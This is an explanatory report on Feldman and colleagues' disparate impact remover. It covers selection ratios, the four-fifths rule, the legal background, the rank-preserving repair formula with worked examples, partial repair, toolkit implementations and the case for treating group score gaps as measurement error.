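# The disparate impact remover: repairing data features to narrow gaps in selection rates

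## Selection rates, the four-fifths ratio and proxy features

The disparate impact remover is a method for editing a data set before training a decision-making program on it. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues introduced it in a 2015 data-mining conference paper, *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*. The method changes numerical columns, such as test scores, so that each group (men and women, say) has the same distribution of values, while keeping the order of people within each group. It aims to make any program trained on the edited columns select from the groups at similar rates. People still disagree about whether it achieves that, how much it reduces accuracy, and what an edited score measures.

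The name comes from United States discrimination law, and so does the 80% threshold that the method tries to meet.

### Selection rate and selection ratio

Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply to a company, which hires 30 of the women and 50 of the men. A group's selection rate is the share of the group that receives the favourable decision, so the rates here are 0.30 and 0.50. The selection ratio is the disadvantaged group's rate divided by the advantaged group's:

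$$\frac{0.30}{0.50} = 0.6$$

Equal rates would give a ratio of 1. Under the four-fifths rule, a federal guideline for employers, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, and the company's 0.6 is well below that. If the company still hired 50 men, it would need to hire 40 women to reach 0.8. With only 80 jobs, hiring 36 women and 44 men would narrowly meet the threshold (about 0.82), but hiring 35 women and 45 men would not.

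Head counts can mislead when groups differ in size. In San José State University's worked table, *"4/5 Rule" Example*, 100 men and 50 women apply, and the employer selects 40 men and 30 women. More men are selected, but their selection rate is 0.40 and the women's is 0.60. The men's rate is below four-fifths of the women's rate, which is 0.48, so the men have a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to require an answer from the employer.

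The table follows the wording in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), which compares each group with whichever group has the highest rate. Feldman and colleagues instead fix the two groups in advance. They write X for the protected attribute (a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which the law restricts decisions), with X = 0 for the group they call the minority and X = 1 for the majority. They write C for the decision. The selection ratio is then

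$$\frac{\Pr(C = \text{yes} \mid X = 0)}{\Pr(C = \text{yes} \mid X = 1)}$$

or, in words, the probability of a yes for someone in group 0 divided by the probability of a yes for someone in group 1. Because the groups are fixed, this version can rise above 1. That happened with some of the partly edited data sets in their experiments, and they regard those results as unfair to the majority. Where an attribute has more than two values, as ethnicity does, they compare each group with the majority, one pair at a time.

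In the technical literature, Feldman and colleagues and many others call the ratio itself "disparate impact", or DI. The name sounds backwards, because a DI of 1 means there is no gap. It is also the name of a legal doctrine, and a low ratio does not by itself make a practice illegal. In this report, "selection ratio" means the number, and "disparate impact" means only the doctrine.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

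American employment law has two main theories of discrimination. Disparate treatment covers decisions made because of a protected attribute, such as rejecting an applicant because she is a woman. Disparate impact covers practices that are neutral on paper but burden a protected group without adequate justification, regardless of the employer's intent. The second theory began with the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Black employees at a generating plant challenged the company's requirement that anyone seeking a job or transfer there have a high school diploma or pass intelligence tests. Neither requirement was meant to measure the ability to learn a particular job. The Court ruled that a practice that excludes Black workers is unlawful if the employer cannot show that it relates to job performance, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate.

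In *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*, which Teaching American History reprints in part, Chief Justice Burger condemned practices that are "fair in form but discriminatory in operation". But he also wrote that Congress had not promised a job to every person regardless of qualifications, and that it had outlawed discriminatory preference for any group, "minority or majority". Employers could keep their tests if they were a reasonable measure of job performance.

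An employer with a ratio of 0.6 may still win a disparate impact case. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, as amended in 1991, requires the employer to show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity", as quoted in the Justice Department's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*. A warehouse that tests how much applicants can lift might select women at a far lower rate than men and still prevail if the work requires that lifting.

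Federal support for the doctrine has since weakened. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, are unconstitutional. The opinion does not amend Title VII, and private and state-law claims are still possible, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026).

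### Why deleting the protected attribute does little

A hiring data set might have one row for each past applicant and columns for test score, years of experience and length of the longest career break. Those columns are the features. Another column holds the label, which is the recorded outcome that the program is supposed to predict, for instance whether the company hired the person. In training, a computer searches for a rule that takes in the features and reproduces the labels as often as possible. The rule it ends up with is a classifier, and the company can then apply it to new applicants, for whom no label exists yet. (Feldman and colleagues write Y for the features and C for the label. Many textbooks use Y for the label, which makes the formulas easy to misread.)

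Deleting the column for sex or race before training can leave information about it in proxies, which are features that are not themselves protected but carry information about a protected attribute. In the classic case, redlining, businesses denied services to people in certain neighbourhoods, and the neighbourhood stood in for race. Xiang (2022) reports that machine-learning researchers call deleting the column "fairness through unawareness" and widely regard it as naive because of such proxies.

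A classifier can produce disparate impact without anyone intending it. Suppose a company's managers favoured men for twenty years, and their hiring decisions became the training labels. Someone deletes the column for sex but keeps the column for career breaks, and most of the applicants with a long break were women. A rule that marks down long breaks will therefore match the old decisions better than one that ignores them, so training favours it. The resulting classifier passes over women even though sex is not one of its inputs.

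Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that also deleting the career-break column, and anything else that looks suspicious, does little to stop proxy discrimination, because a system without the intuitive proxies will use less intuitive ones. Combinations of columns make the problem worse. Height is a moderate clue to someone's sex, but height together with shoe size and grip strength is a very good one, and a data set with hundreds of columns has more combinations than anybody could check by eye. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development nonetheless once proposed to shield housing algorithms from disparate impact liability if they used neither protected attributes nor close proxies for them, though according to Xiang the final rule left out the language on algorithms.

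Deleting proxy features also discards information that an employer has good reason to want. A skills test can be a sound measure of ability and still have different average scores for two groups, which makes it both a qualification and a proxy. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, points out that there is no obvious way to decide how strongly a relevant feature may correlate with a protected one before it becomes worrying, or how relevant a feature must be to justify keeping it despite the correlation. The diploma requirement in *Griggs* was an easier case because the company could not connect it to the work.

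Cofone, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, describes the resulting conflict as a paradox. A decision-maker must not consider the protected attribute if they are to avoid disparate treatment, but must consider it to avoid disparate impact, since nobody can find or correct a gap between groups without knowing who is in which group. Cofone proposes modifying the information instead of blocking it or letting it through unchanged.

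### Three places to intervene

Someone who wants to narrow a gap in selection rates can act before, during or after training.

Acting before training means changing the data, which is called pre-processing. Acting during training means changing what the computer searches for. Kamishima and colleagues, whose work Feldman and colleagues discuss, added a penalty for prejudicial outcomes, so that the search gives up some agreement with the labels to get a smaller difference between groups. They found that accuracy fell as the prejudice did. Acting after training means changing the decisions based on the classifier's scores without changing the classifier, for example by setting a lower passing score for one group.

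Feldman and colleagues' disparate impact remover edits the features directly and leaves the labels unchanged. Earlier methods also modified the training data, but in other ways. Some researchers changed the labels, switching as few past decisions as they could. Others left every entry alone and gave some rows more weight than others in training. Zemel and colleagues replaced the features with a learned representation.

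Because the edit leaves the labels unchanged, a classifier using the edited data is still trained to reproduce the old outcomes. If the company's managers were biased, their bias remains in the label column. The edit is meant to remove the information in the features that would let a classifier reproduce that bias along group lines.

Changing the data has the practical advantage of leaving the choice of classifier open. An edited data set can be used with almost any training procedure, whereas a penalty applied during training has to be built into a particular one.

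### The two problems in the 2015 paper

Feldman and colleagues explain their task with a story about two people, Alice and Bob. Alice runs a program that makes decisions, perhaps about hiring. The law bars her from using the protected attribute, and she says she uses only the other columns. Bob has to check whether her decisions could expose her to a disparate impact claim. He has the data but cannot inspect her program.

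In the certification problem, Bob must guarantee that no classifier using a data set's features could produce a selection ratio of 0.8 or less. The guarantee has to cover every outcome a classifier might predict, including outcomes that are not in the label column. For example, Alice might collect records to predict whom to hire and use them next year to predict who will resign, and the guarantee should hold for both uses. Bob's method depends on whether anyone can guess people's group from their features.

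If the data set fails, Alice can ask for a version that would pass. Producing that version is the removal problem, and the disparate impact remover is the proposed solution. It takes the data set (X, Y, C) and returns (X, Ȳ, C), editing the features Y but leaving the protected attribute X and the labels C unchanged. It keeps the labels so that a classifier can still learn to predict them, as far as the edited features allow. The procedure handles only numerical features, and the paper leaves categorical ones, such as occupation, to future work.

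There are several reasons to test and repair the data rather than the program that makes the decisions. A lender or an employer may refuse to disclose the program, and even an open program can be hard to explain to a court. There is also a legal reason. "Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact" interprets *Griggs* as treating the use of a protected attribute and the use of proxies with the same effect alike, so a test can examine possible outcomes without judging the process. Programs also change. An auditor who has checked one classifier can't be certain about its replacement, while a guarantee about the data would cover whatever the decision-maker trains on it next.

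Certification requires less trust in Alice than repair does. It does not depend on her intentions, because Bob never relies on her account of her program. Repair works only if Alice acts in good faith by training on the edited columns and using them for her decisions, and the mathematics does not prevent her from going back to the originals.

Covering every possible classifier is also a very demanding standard, because it includes perverse classifiers that no employer would use. A data set with a height column could fail because somebody might hire on height alone, even if Alice's own program gives height no weight. In milder cases from Feldman and colleagues' experiments, some data sets failed certification although a particular classifier trained on them kept its ratio above 0.8. They do not count these failures as mistakes, because for each such data set they found another classifier whose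 ratio was close to 0.8 or below it.

Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that business necessity, the employer's defence in *Griggs*, can excuse a disparate impact, but their definitions of the two problems don't consider whether a feature relates to the job. If a height column and a carefully validated skills test reveal group membership equally well, they count equally against the data set, and full repair edits both in the same way.

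## How the repair changes each feature

The disparate impact remover works on one column at a time. For a column of test scores, it first finds each person's rank within their own group, such as a woman's rank among the women. It then combines the groups' distributions into one common distribution and gives each person the score at their rank in that distribution. After this procedure, called full repair, a woman at the 90th percentile of women and a man at the 90th percentile of men have the same score, even if their original scores were far apart.

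### The formula

Let $F_x(y)$ be the share of group $x$ with a value of $y$ or less. For a person in group $x$ with value $y$, this share is their rank within the group, between 0 and 1. The quantile function $F_x^{-1}(u)$ gives the value at rank $u$. If half the men score 400 or less, then $F_{\text{men}}(400) = 0.5$ and $F_{\text{men}}^{-1}(0.5) = 400$.

Feldman and colleagues define the common distribution, which they call $A$, through its quantile function:

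$$F_A^{-1}(u) = \operatorname{median}_{x}\, F_x^{-1}(u)$$

At each rank, in other words, list the value that each group has there and take the median of the list. With two groups, the median is the midpoint. A person in group $x$ with value $y$ then receives

$$\bar{y} = F_A^{-1}(F_x(y))$$

The paper illustrates this with invented scores on the SAT, a college entrance test. Women's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, and men's scores follow one with a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. Averaging the women's and men's scores at each rank gives another bell curve, whose mean (475) and standard deviation (75) are the averages of the original two.

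A man who scored 500 is two standard deviations above the men's mean, so he moves to two standard deviations above the new mean, which is 625. A woman who scored 750 is also two standard deviations up, and she moves down to 625. (The paper puts both students at the 95th percentile. Two standard deviations above the mean is really about the 98th, but the repaired scores are right, since the two students share a rank either way.)

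The repair raises men's scores by different amounts. A man with the average score of 400 gains 75 points, one with 500 gains 125, and one with 300 gains 25. Women at the same ranks lose the same amounts.

The repair keeps members of each group in their original order. Feldman and colleagues say that such a repair "strongly preserves rank", and they want this so that a program can keep choosing stronger applicants over weaker ones. The order is not preserved between groups, so a man who scored 500 on the original test ends up at 625, while a woman with the same score ends up at about 438.

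Once men and women have the same distribution of repaired scores, the score is useless for guessing someone's sex. Women make up the same share of people at every score as in the whole data set, so no guess based on that column alone can have a balanced error rate below 0.5. The method repairs each other column separately in the same way, but combinations of repaired columns can still reveal someone's sex.

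### Why the target is a median

Any common distribution would hide the groups equally well. The method could give everybody a score of 500, but then the column would be worthless. Feldman and colleagues choose the distribution that requires the least movement, and they measure movement by the earth mover's distance. Picture two distributions as two heaps of earth spread along a line. The distance between them is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, where work is the amount of earth times how far it travels. On a line, matching the heaps rank by rank is a cheapest way to do it, so the distance is the average gap between values at the same rank:

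$$d(P, Q) = \int_0^1 \left| F_P^{-1}(u) - F_Q^{-1}(u) \right| du$$

We can minimise the sum of the distances from all the groups to the target by minimising it at each rank separately. Suppose three groups have the values 400, 450 and 600 at some rank. A target of 450, the median, requires 50 + 0 + 150 = 200 points of movement. Raising the target by one point brings it closer to one group and further from two, so the total rises to 201, and lowering it by one point has the same effect. Using the mean, about 483, would require about 233 points. The median minimises the total movement for any list of values.

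To form a valid distribution, the medians must never fall as the rank rises. This condition holds because each group's own values never fall as the rank rises, so the median across groups at each rank can't fall either.

With only two groups, the median is one of many targets that minimize the total change. At the rank where the men have 500 and the women 750, any target from 500 to 750 requires a total change of 250 points. Moving the men all the way up to the women's distribution and leaving the women unchanged would therefore require the same total change as moving both groups to the midpoint. Using the midpoint is a further choice that makes both groups move equally far.

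Later researchers have reached the same midpoint using optimal transport. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018) describes full repair as moving each group to a Wasserstein barycentre, a kind of average of distributions. Measuring movement by squared distance penalizes large moves disproportionately and makes the midpoint the single best target for two equally weighted groups. *Optimal Transport for Fairness* (2024) uses that midpoint because it puts an equal expected cost on both groups, and describes it as the widely adopted target.

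Moving both groups to the midpoint treats the groups equally but ignores their sizes. With 900 men and 100 women, the men's values change as much as the women's. *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (2025) instead weights the average by group size, so the target lies closer to the larger group and most people's values change less.

### Ten applicants

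A smaller example shows how the repair affects decisions. Five applicants from group A and five from group B take a test, and the company hires everyone who scores 64 or more.

| Rank within group | Group A, original | Group B, original | Both groups, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 50 | 40 | 45 |
| Fourth | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| Middle | 70 | 60 | 65 |
| Second | 80 | 70 | 75 |
| Highest | 90 | 80 | 85 |

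On the original scores, the company hires three of the five in group A and two of the five in group B. The selection rates are 0.6 and 0.4 and the selection ratio is 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule. After full repair, the middle applicant in group B has 65 instead of 60 and gets a job. Three people in each group now pass, and the ratio is 1. (In terms of original scores, the company now has a cut-off of 69 for group A and 59 for group B.)

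The same repair can also close the gap by taking a job away from someone in group A. If the cut-off were 68, the original decisions would be the same, but the repaired score of 65 would be too low for either middle applicant. The ratio would again rise to 1.

Even when repair makes the two groups' scores identical, the groups may not get the same number of jobs. If the company fills five jobs from the top of the repaired list, the two applicants with 85 and the two with 75 get the first four, and the two middle applicants tie at 65 for the fifth. However the company breaks the tie, one group gets three jobs and the other gets two.

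The repair doesn't change the labels. Suppose the company hired everyone with an original score of 64 or more, and it trains a classifier to reproduce those decisions from the repaired scores. The middle applicant in group A has the label "hired" and the middle applicant in group B has the label "not hired", but both now have a score of 65. A classifier that uses only this score must make the same prediction for both, so it misclassifies at least one of the ten applicants, whereas a cut-off of 64 on the original scores classifies all ten correctly.

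### Partial repair

A company that does not want to give up that much agreement with its labels can repair the scores partially. The repair level λ ranges from 0 (no change) to 1 (full repair). Feldman and colleagues offer two versions of partial repair, which differ in how they define a score that is partly repaired.

Geometric repair takes a weighted average of the original value and the fully repaired one:

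$$\bar{y} = (1 - \lambda)\, y + \lambda\, F_A^{-1}(F_x(y))$$

At λ = 0.5, the middle applicant's value falls from 70 to 67.5 in group A and rises from 60 to 62.5 in group B, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 5. Each group's distribution moves exactly the fraction λ of its earth mover's distance to the common distribution. Geometric repair also preserves rank within groups. If one person's original value is higher than another's, their fully repaired value is at least as high, so the weighted average of the two is also higher when λ is below 1. At λ = 1, the order is that of full repair.

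The selection ratio doesn't change as smoothly with λ as the scores do. In the ten-applicant example with the cut-off of 64, the decision can change only for the middle applicant in group B, whose score is 60 + 5λ. That score reaches 64 when λ is 0.8, so the ratio stays at 0.67 below that level and jumps to 1 at it. With thousands of applicants the steps would be much smaller, but a repair level of 0.5 still wouldn't necessarily halve the gap in selection rates.

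Combinatorial repair moves people along a list of existing values instead of along the number line. At each rank, it lists the groups' values in order, finds the person's place in the list, and moves them a fraction λ of the way to the middle place. (Taken literally, the printed formula gives everyone a place of zero at full repair, but the description in words is clear enough.) In their experiments, Feldman and colleagues instead use the list of all valid values for the feature. This suits a column such as number of children, where geometric repair could produce 1.5.

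However, combinatorial repair can reverse the order of two people in the same group. Suppose five groups have values of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 at one rank and, in the same group order, 11, 21, 31, 60 and 51 at the next rank up. Someone in the last group with a 50 is in fifth place among the values at that rank. At λ = 0.5 they move halfway to third place, landing in fourth, and receive 40. Someone in the same group with a 51 is in fourth place, because another group has a 60. Halfway from fourth to third rounds down to third, so this person receives 31, nine points less than the person who started with 50.

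Feldman and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that a higher λ in combinatorial repair reliably makes group membership harder to guess.

*Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) describes a later alternative called random repair, in which λ is the probability of using the common distribution in place of the group's original one. If this were applied person by person to the ten applicants, λ = 0.5 would give the middle applicant in group B an equal chance of moving to 65 or staying at 60. That applicant's chance of a job would rise steadily with λ instead of jumping at 0.8, but two people with the same score in the same group could receive different repaired scores.

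### Small groups and tied scores

The formulas assume that every group has someone at every rank, but this isn't true of real data sets. Feldman and colleagues therefore set the number of ranks to the size of the smallest group. If a data set has 1,000 men and 200 women, each group is sorted by score and split into 200 buckets, with one woman or five men in each. The median of the five men's scores represents their bucket, and the repaired value at each rank is the median of the representative values across groups.

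Full repair therefore gives all five men in a bucket the same score, even if their original scores differed. No man moves ahead of another, but some of the differences between them disappear. More differences disappear when the smallest group is smaller. With only ten women, for example, the 1,000 men would end up with ten distinct scores. According to RDocumentation, the R version of the method works best when the groups are similar in size.

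MathWorks' *disparateImpactRemover*, a MATLAB version of the method, uses as many quantiles as the smallest group has members, up to 100. One MathWorks example repairs blood pressure readings that a classifier will use to predict who smokes. The data cover 53 female and 47 male patients, so the function uses 47 quantiles. When the smallest group has more than 100 members, the cap makes the quantiles coarser than in Feldman and colleagues' procedure.

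Ties in the original data cause a different problem. Census data, which researchers often use to test these methods, has a column for capital gains, and most people have none. Suppose 90% of men and 95% of women have zero capital gains. The formula gives everyone with the same sex and the same original value the same repaired value, so it can't separate the women's zeros to bring their share down to 90%. The two distributions can match only if the repair also merges some distinct values or splits the zeros at random. Proofs that full repair makes the groups identical depend on the data having no such ties.

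### Categories and several protected attributes

Feldman and colleagues drop all unordered categories, such as occupation, before repairing the data, because values with no natural order have no percentiles. They convert ordered categories, such as levels of education, to whole numbers, then rescale each feature to run from 0 to 1. They also remove the protected attributes from the features that the classifier sees, though the repair itself still uses the attribute it repairs for.

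Dropping the unordered categories loses useful information about jobs and employers, but keeping them unrepaired could undo the repair. The census data's "relationship" column includes the values "Husband" and "Wife". A classifier could use these values to infer the sex of many people in the data, however carefully their ages and working hours were repaired. MathWorks advises users to consider training only on continuous and ordered features after repair.

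*Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) later extended the repair to unordered categories. The target for each category is the median of the groups' shares in it, and the repair moves people between categories until every group meets the targets, changing as few entries as possible. If 20% of men and 40% of women are in clerical jobs, the target is 30%, and the repair changes the recorded occupation of some men and some women. Because unordered categories don't rank people, the choice of which clerical workers to move is arbitrary.

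To repair for more than one protected attribute, Feldman and colleagues treat each combination as a group. Repairing for sex and race together, with race simplified to white and non-white, gives four groups: white men, white women, non-white men and non-white women. Each group has its own ranking, and the common value at each rank is the median of the four groups' values. Adding attributes multiplies the number of groups and shrinks the smallest one, which makes the buckets coarser for every group.

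The groups do not have to be defined by a protected attribute. Feldman and colleagues cite the Texas law that admits the top ten percent of every high school class to the University of Texas. The law ranks students within their own school, and the school they attended correlates with race.

### New applicants

A company that trains a classifier on repaired scores must also repair the score of every later applicant. To do so, it needs to know the applicant's group, even though the classifier doesn't take the protected attribute as an input. The repair formula uses the rank $F_x(y)$, which is a rank within group $x$, so in the ten-applicant example an original score of 60 becomes 55 for someone in group A and 65 for someone in group B.

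Giving the classifier original scores instead would undo the effect of the repair. If the company trained on the repaired scores, chose a cut-off of 64, and then applied it to original scores, the ratio among the same ten people would return to 0.67. MathWorks warns that predictions on untransformed data will be inaccurate.

A new applicant can be ranked against the training data or against the other people in a new batch. The first method keeps the quantiles from the training data and looks up each newcomer in them. MathWorks' function stores the transformation for this purpose, and needs the new person's group to apply it. The second method runs the whole repair again on each new batch. In Holistic AI's *Source code for holisticai.bias.mitigation.preprocessing.disparate_impact_remover*, the fitting step stores nothing, and the transforming step takes a batch of people's features and groups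 and repairs the features from scratch.

The two options can give the same person different scores. Suppose next year's applicants from group A have the same scores as before, but those from group B have 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100. Under the stored transformation, a 60 in group B still becomes 65 and passes. Under a fresh repair, the 60 is the lowest score in its group, so it becomes 55, the midpoint of 50 and 60, and fails. The applicant's result would depend on who else from the same group applied that year. A fresh repair also doesn't work for a lender who assesses one person at a time, since there are no other applicants to rank that person against.

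Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024) note in *Overcoming Representation Bias in Fairness-Aware data Repair using Optimal Transport* that standard repairs apply only to the data used to learn them. Their method learns a repair from a sample with known groups, using a stopping rule that determines when there is enough data from each group, and then applies the repair to new data from the same population.

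### The version in AI Fairness 360

Many people who use the disparate impact remover get it from AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), an open-source toolkit that IBM researchers built to bring fairness methods together. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) introduced the toolkit with nine algorithms for reducing bias and more than 71 measures for detecting it.

In AIF360, the user chooses a repair level (1 by default) and a single protected attribute. The code passes the features to a separate package, BlackBoxAuditing, whose page, *Sample Implementation of Gradient Feature Auditing (GFA)*, links it to the 2015 paper. BlackBoxAuditing's own command-line tool accepts several protected features at once and lets the user exclude chosen columns from the repair, but AIF360 offers neither option. Lale, a library that wraps AIF360's version, accepts several protected attributes and combines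 them into one. Its combined reference group contains only people who belong to the reference group on every attribute, such as white men. This is cruder than the four-group repair for sex and race, because white women and non-white men both fall outside the reference group.

After the repair, AIF360 puts the protected attribute back among the features, so the user has to delete that column before training. AIF360 always copies these values from the first protected attribute in the data set. If a data set lists sex and then race, and the user repairs for race, the code writes the values for sex into the race column.

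The toolkit also encodes categories as numbers when it prepares a data set, so unordered categories reach the repair code as if they were ordinary numerical columns unless the user removes them. Feldman and colleagues avoided this by dropping unordered categories.

Like Holistic AI's version, AIF360's does not store a transformation for later use. The AIF360 documentation lists separate methods for fitting and transforming, but the remover's code defines only a combined method, which repairs whatever data set it receives. The documentation also warns that test data will get the same treatment as training data only if each group has the same distribution of features in both. The batch with the stronger group B applicants would not meet that condition.

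Someone checking whether the repair worked can also pick the wrong measure. Bellamy and colleagues provide one version of the selection ratio for data sets and another for a classifier's predictions. The data set version uses the labels, which the repair doesn't change, so the ratio is the same before and after repair. The prediction version can differ, but the user must first train a classifier on the repaired features and collect its predictions.

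In *BiMi Sheets*, Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) searched the online documentation of 20 implementations of bias-reduction methods for basic facts about each. For AIF360's disparate impact remover, they could not find a description of the overall approach, a definition of the kind of fairness it aims for, or a clear statement of whether it handles protected attributes with more than two values.

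### Hiding a feature to audit a model

Adler and colleagues used the same repair to measure how much an existing model relies on a feature indirectly, through proxies, without seeing inside the model. To test a lending model for reliance on race, they would repair all the other columns so that race can no longer be predicted from them, run the unchanged model on the repaired data, and measure how far its accuracy falls. They take this drop as the indirect influence of race.

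Any feature can take the place of the protected attribute in such an audit. For a numerical feature, such as income, Adler and colleagues first sort people into bins and treat the bins as groups. They acknowledge that because the procedure repairs one column at a time, it may not remove, and so may not measure, all of a feature's influence.

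## The case for repair: group gaps in the data as measurement error

An employer who tests applicants usually wants to know something the test can't measure directly, such as how well they will do the job. Supporters of repair argue that a gap between two groups' scores often comes from the test, not the people who took it. On this view, repair corrects a faulty measurement, and a classifier may be better after repair even if it agrees less with past decisions.

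### Traits and measurements

Three of the five researchers who introduced the method in 2015 set out the assumptions behind this argument in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016). The paper separates the traits a decision-maker cares about (the "construct space") from the features that can be recorded (the "observed space"). A college may want students with grit, but it can't observe grit, so it uses a questionnaire score. An employer may want people who know the job, and count their years of experience instead.

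Random errors in such measurements can make decisions worse for everyone. Friedler and colleagues are more concerned with structural bias, their term for measurement that distorts differences between groups more than differences within them. They cite research finding that verbal questions on the SAT work differently for African-American test takers, which casts doubt on the scores as a measure of that group's ability.

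A decision-maker can't tell from the data alone how much of a gap is distortion, so they have to start from an assumption, though outside evidence sometimes helps. Friedler and colleagues describe two such assumptions. The face-value assumption, which they call "what you see is what you get", is that the features closely match the traits. The equal-groups assumption, which they call "we're all equal", is that the groups have nearly the same distribution of the trait, so any large gap in the feature is a distortion.

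Some people hold the equal-groups assumption because they believe the groups really are alike in the trait. Others accept that the groups differ today but think a decision-maker should treat them as equal, because the difference comes from things outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school. The mathematics is the same either way, but the second reason is a moral position, so better measurement could not refute it.

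The choice also depends on what the decision is for. A college that wants students who have already achieved a lot might treat exam results as accurate. If it wants students with high potential at birth, the same results could be a badly distorted measure of that potential, even if every exam was marked perfectly.

Friedler and colleagues prove that, under the equal-groups assumption, any procedure that gives the groups similar outcomes is non-discriminatory, meaning that it does not distort differences between groups much more than differences within them. The proof is that if the groups are close together in both the trait and the decisions, the step from trait to decision can't have moved them far apart. But this result is only about groups, so picking the same share of each group by lottery would also count as non-discriminatory. To show that repair picks the right people, its supporters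 also need an argument about rank.

### When repair restores the right order

Suppose that a trait $t$ has the same distribution $G$ in every group. The test turns the trait into a score $y = h_x(t)$, where the function $h_x$ can differ between groups but always gives a higher score to the person with more of the trait. It might subtract ten points from everyone in one group, or squeeze that group's best scores together. A person's rank within their group is then

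$$F_x(y) = \Pr(h_x(T) \le h_x(t) \mid x) = \Pr(T \le t \mid x) = G(t)$$

The middle step works because $h_x$ keeps people in order, and the last because all the groups share the distribution $G$. Putting this rank into the formula for full repair gives

$$\bar{y} = F_A^{-1}(F_x(y)) = F_A^{-1}(G(t))$$

The group $x$ no longer appears on the right-hand side. Two people with the same level of the trait get the same repaired score, and someone with more of the trait gets a higher one, whichever groups they belong to. The repaired scores therefore rank people correctly by the trait, though they may not be on the right scale.

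In the example of the company with ten applicants, if the test understated the skill of everyone in group B by ten points, the two middle applicants, who scored 70 and 60, both have a true skill of 70. The original cut-off wrongly separates them, but full repair gives them both a score of 65, so both get jobs.

But if the scores are accurate, the same repair introduces an error. The middle applicant in group B and the second-lowest in group A both have a true skill of 60, but repair raises the first to 65 and lowers the second to 55, so only the applicant from group B gets a job. When the gap between groups is larger, repair can reverse people's order. In the invented SAT data, it lowers a woman's score from 600 to about 513 and raises a man's from 500 to 625.

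Friedler and colleagues acknowledge that when groups really differ in the trait, equalising the outcomes discriminates against the group that performs better. But they also show that leaving the data alone is not neutral, because if the measurement exaggerates a real difference, a procedure that follows the data closely discriminates against the group that performs worse.

The argument from rank also requires the test to order people correctly within each group. If a noisy test puts weaker women above stronger women, repair keeps them in that order.

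### Gaps that are partly real

Measurement may exaggerate a real difference instead of creating a false one. Suppose that six of the ten points between groups A and B are distortion and four are real, so that the middle applicants have true skills of 70 and 66. The original scores overstate the gap between them by six points, while full repair removes the gap and so understates it by four. Full repair is therefore more accurate than no repair, and in this simple case it would be whenever distortion made up more than half of the gap. A repair level of 0.6 would leave the correct gap of four points.

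Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann (2017), in *Matching Code and Law*, present a method for such intermediate positions. It moves each group's scores a fraction θ of the way to a common distribution, where θ = 0 corresponds to the face-value assumption and θ = 1 to the equal-groups assumption. With a single score and two groups of equal size, this gives the same result as Feldman and colleagues' geometric repair with λ = θ. Zehlike and colleagues mainly apply their method to a finished score, such as a credit rating, rather than to each input column.

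They illustrate it with a college that admits the top half of its applicants. The applicants form two equally large groups, one with scores from 0 to 0.5 and the other with scores from 0.5 to 1. On the raw scores, the college admits everybody in the higher-scoring group and nobody in the other. At θ = 1, both groups' scores run from 0.25 to 0.75, and the college admits half of each. The upper half of the lower-scoring group now ranks above the lower half of the higher-scoring group, although everyone in the lower-scoring group had a lower raw score. Zehlike and colleagues call this the price of group fairness.

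They also suggest choosing θ to satisfy the four-fifths rule, but this can give a different value from choosing θ to match how much of the gap is distortion. Suppose that scores are spread evenly within each group. A college that thinks half of the gap is distortion would choose θ = 0.5 and admit 25% of the lower-scoring group and 75% of the other, a selection ratio of one third. Reaching the rule's ratio of 0.8 would take a θ of about 0.89, and the college would need some other reason to choose that value.

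Zehlike and colleagues allow a different θ for each group, so that a group facing more bias gets a larger correction. But they warn that a high θ can hurt a disadvantaged group that scores above the common distribution, because the method then lowers its members' scores. They advise looking at each group's raw performance before setting θ, and call the choice "deeply normative". *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) uses the same mathematics to interpolate between three fairness criteria that a decision-maker usually can't satisfy together.

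### Accuracy when the labels are biased

A classifier's accuracy is measured by its agreement with the labels, which may record past discrimination. Critics often object that repair lowers accuracy, and Feldman and colleagues reply that "lower classification accuracy may actually be the desired result" if discriminatory decisions made the classifier accurate.

Among the ten applicants, a classifier that accepts repaired scores of 65 or more disagrees with one of the company's past decisions, the rejection of the middle applicant in group B. If the test understated group B's skill by ten points, that rejection was a mistake. Judged by true skill, the classifier would then be right about all ten applicants and the original cut-off about nine.

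The problem is especially clear in one of Feldman and colleagues' own data sets, which covers 118 firefighters who took the promotion exam at issue in the Supreme Court case *Ricci v. DeStefano*. The data had no labels, so they labelled everyone with an unrepaired score of at least 70% as a pass. Any repair that changes who passes therefore counts as a loss of accuracy, even if the exam poorly predicted who would make a good officer. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that the exam may not have measured ability perfectly, but use these labels because they had no better ones.

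*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) makes a related point about fairness tests that compare decisions with a recorded "ground truth". If past discrimination shaped that record, using it in the tests helps continue that discrimination.

This reply is strongest for labels that record somebody's judgement, such as a manager's decision to hire. It is weaker for labels that record an event, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan, though discrimination elsewhere can affect repayment too. A fall in accuracy isn't evidence of bias in the labels, because accuracy would also fall if the labels were sound and repair had removed useful information.

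### Research on learning from biased data

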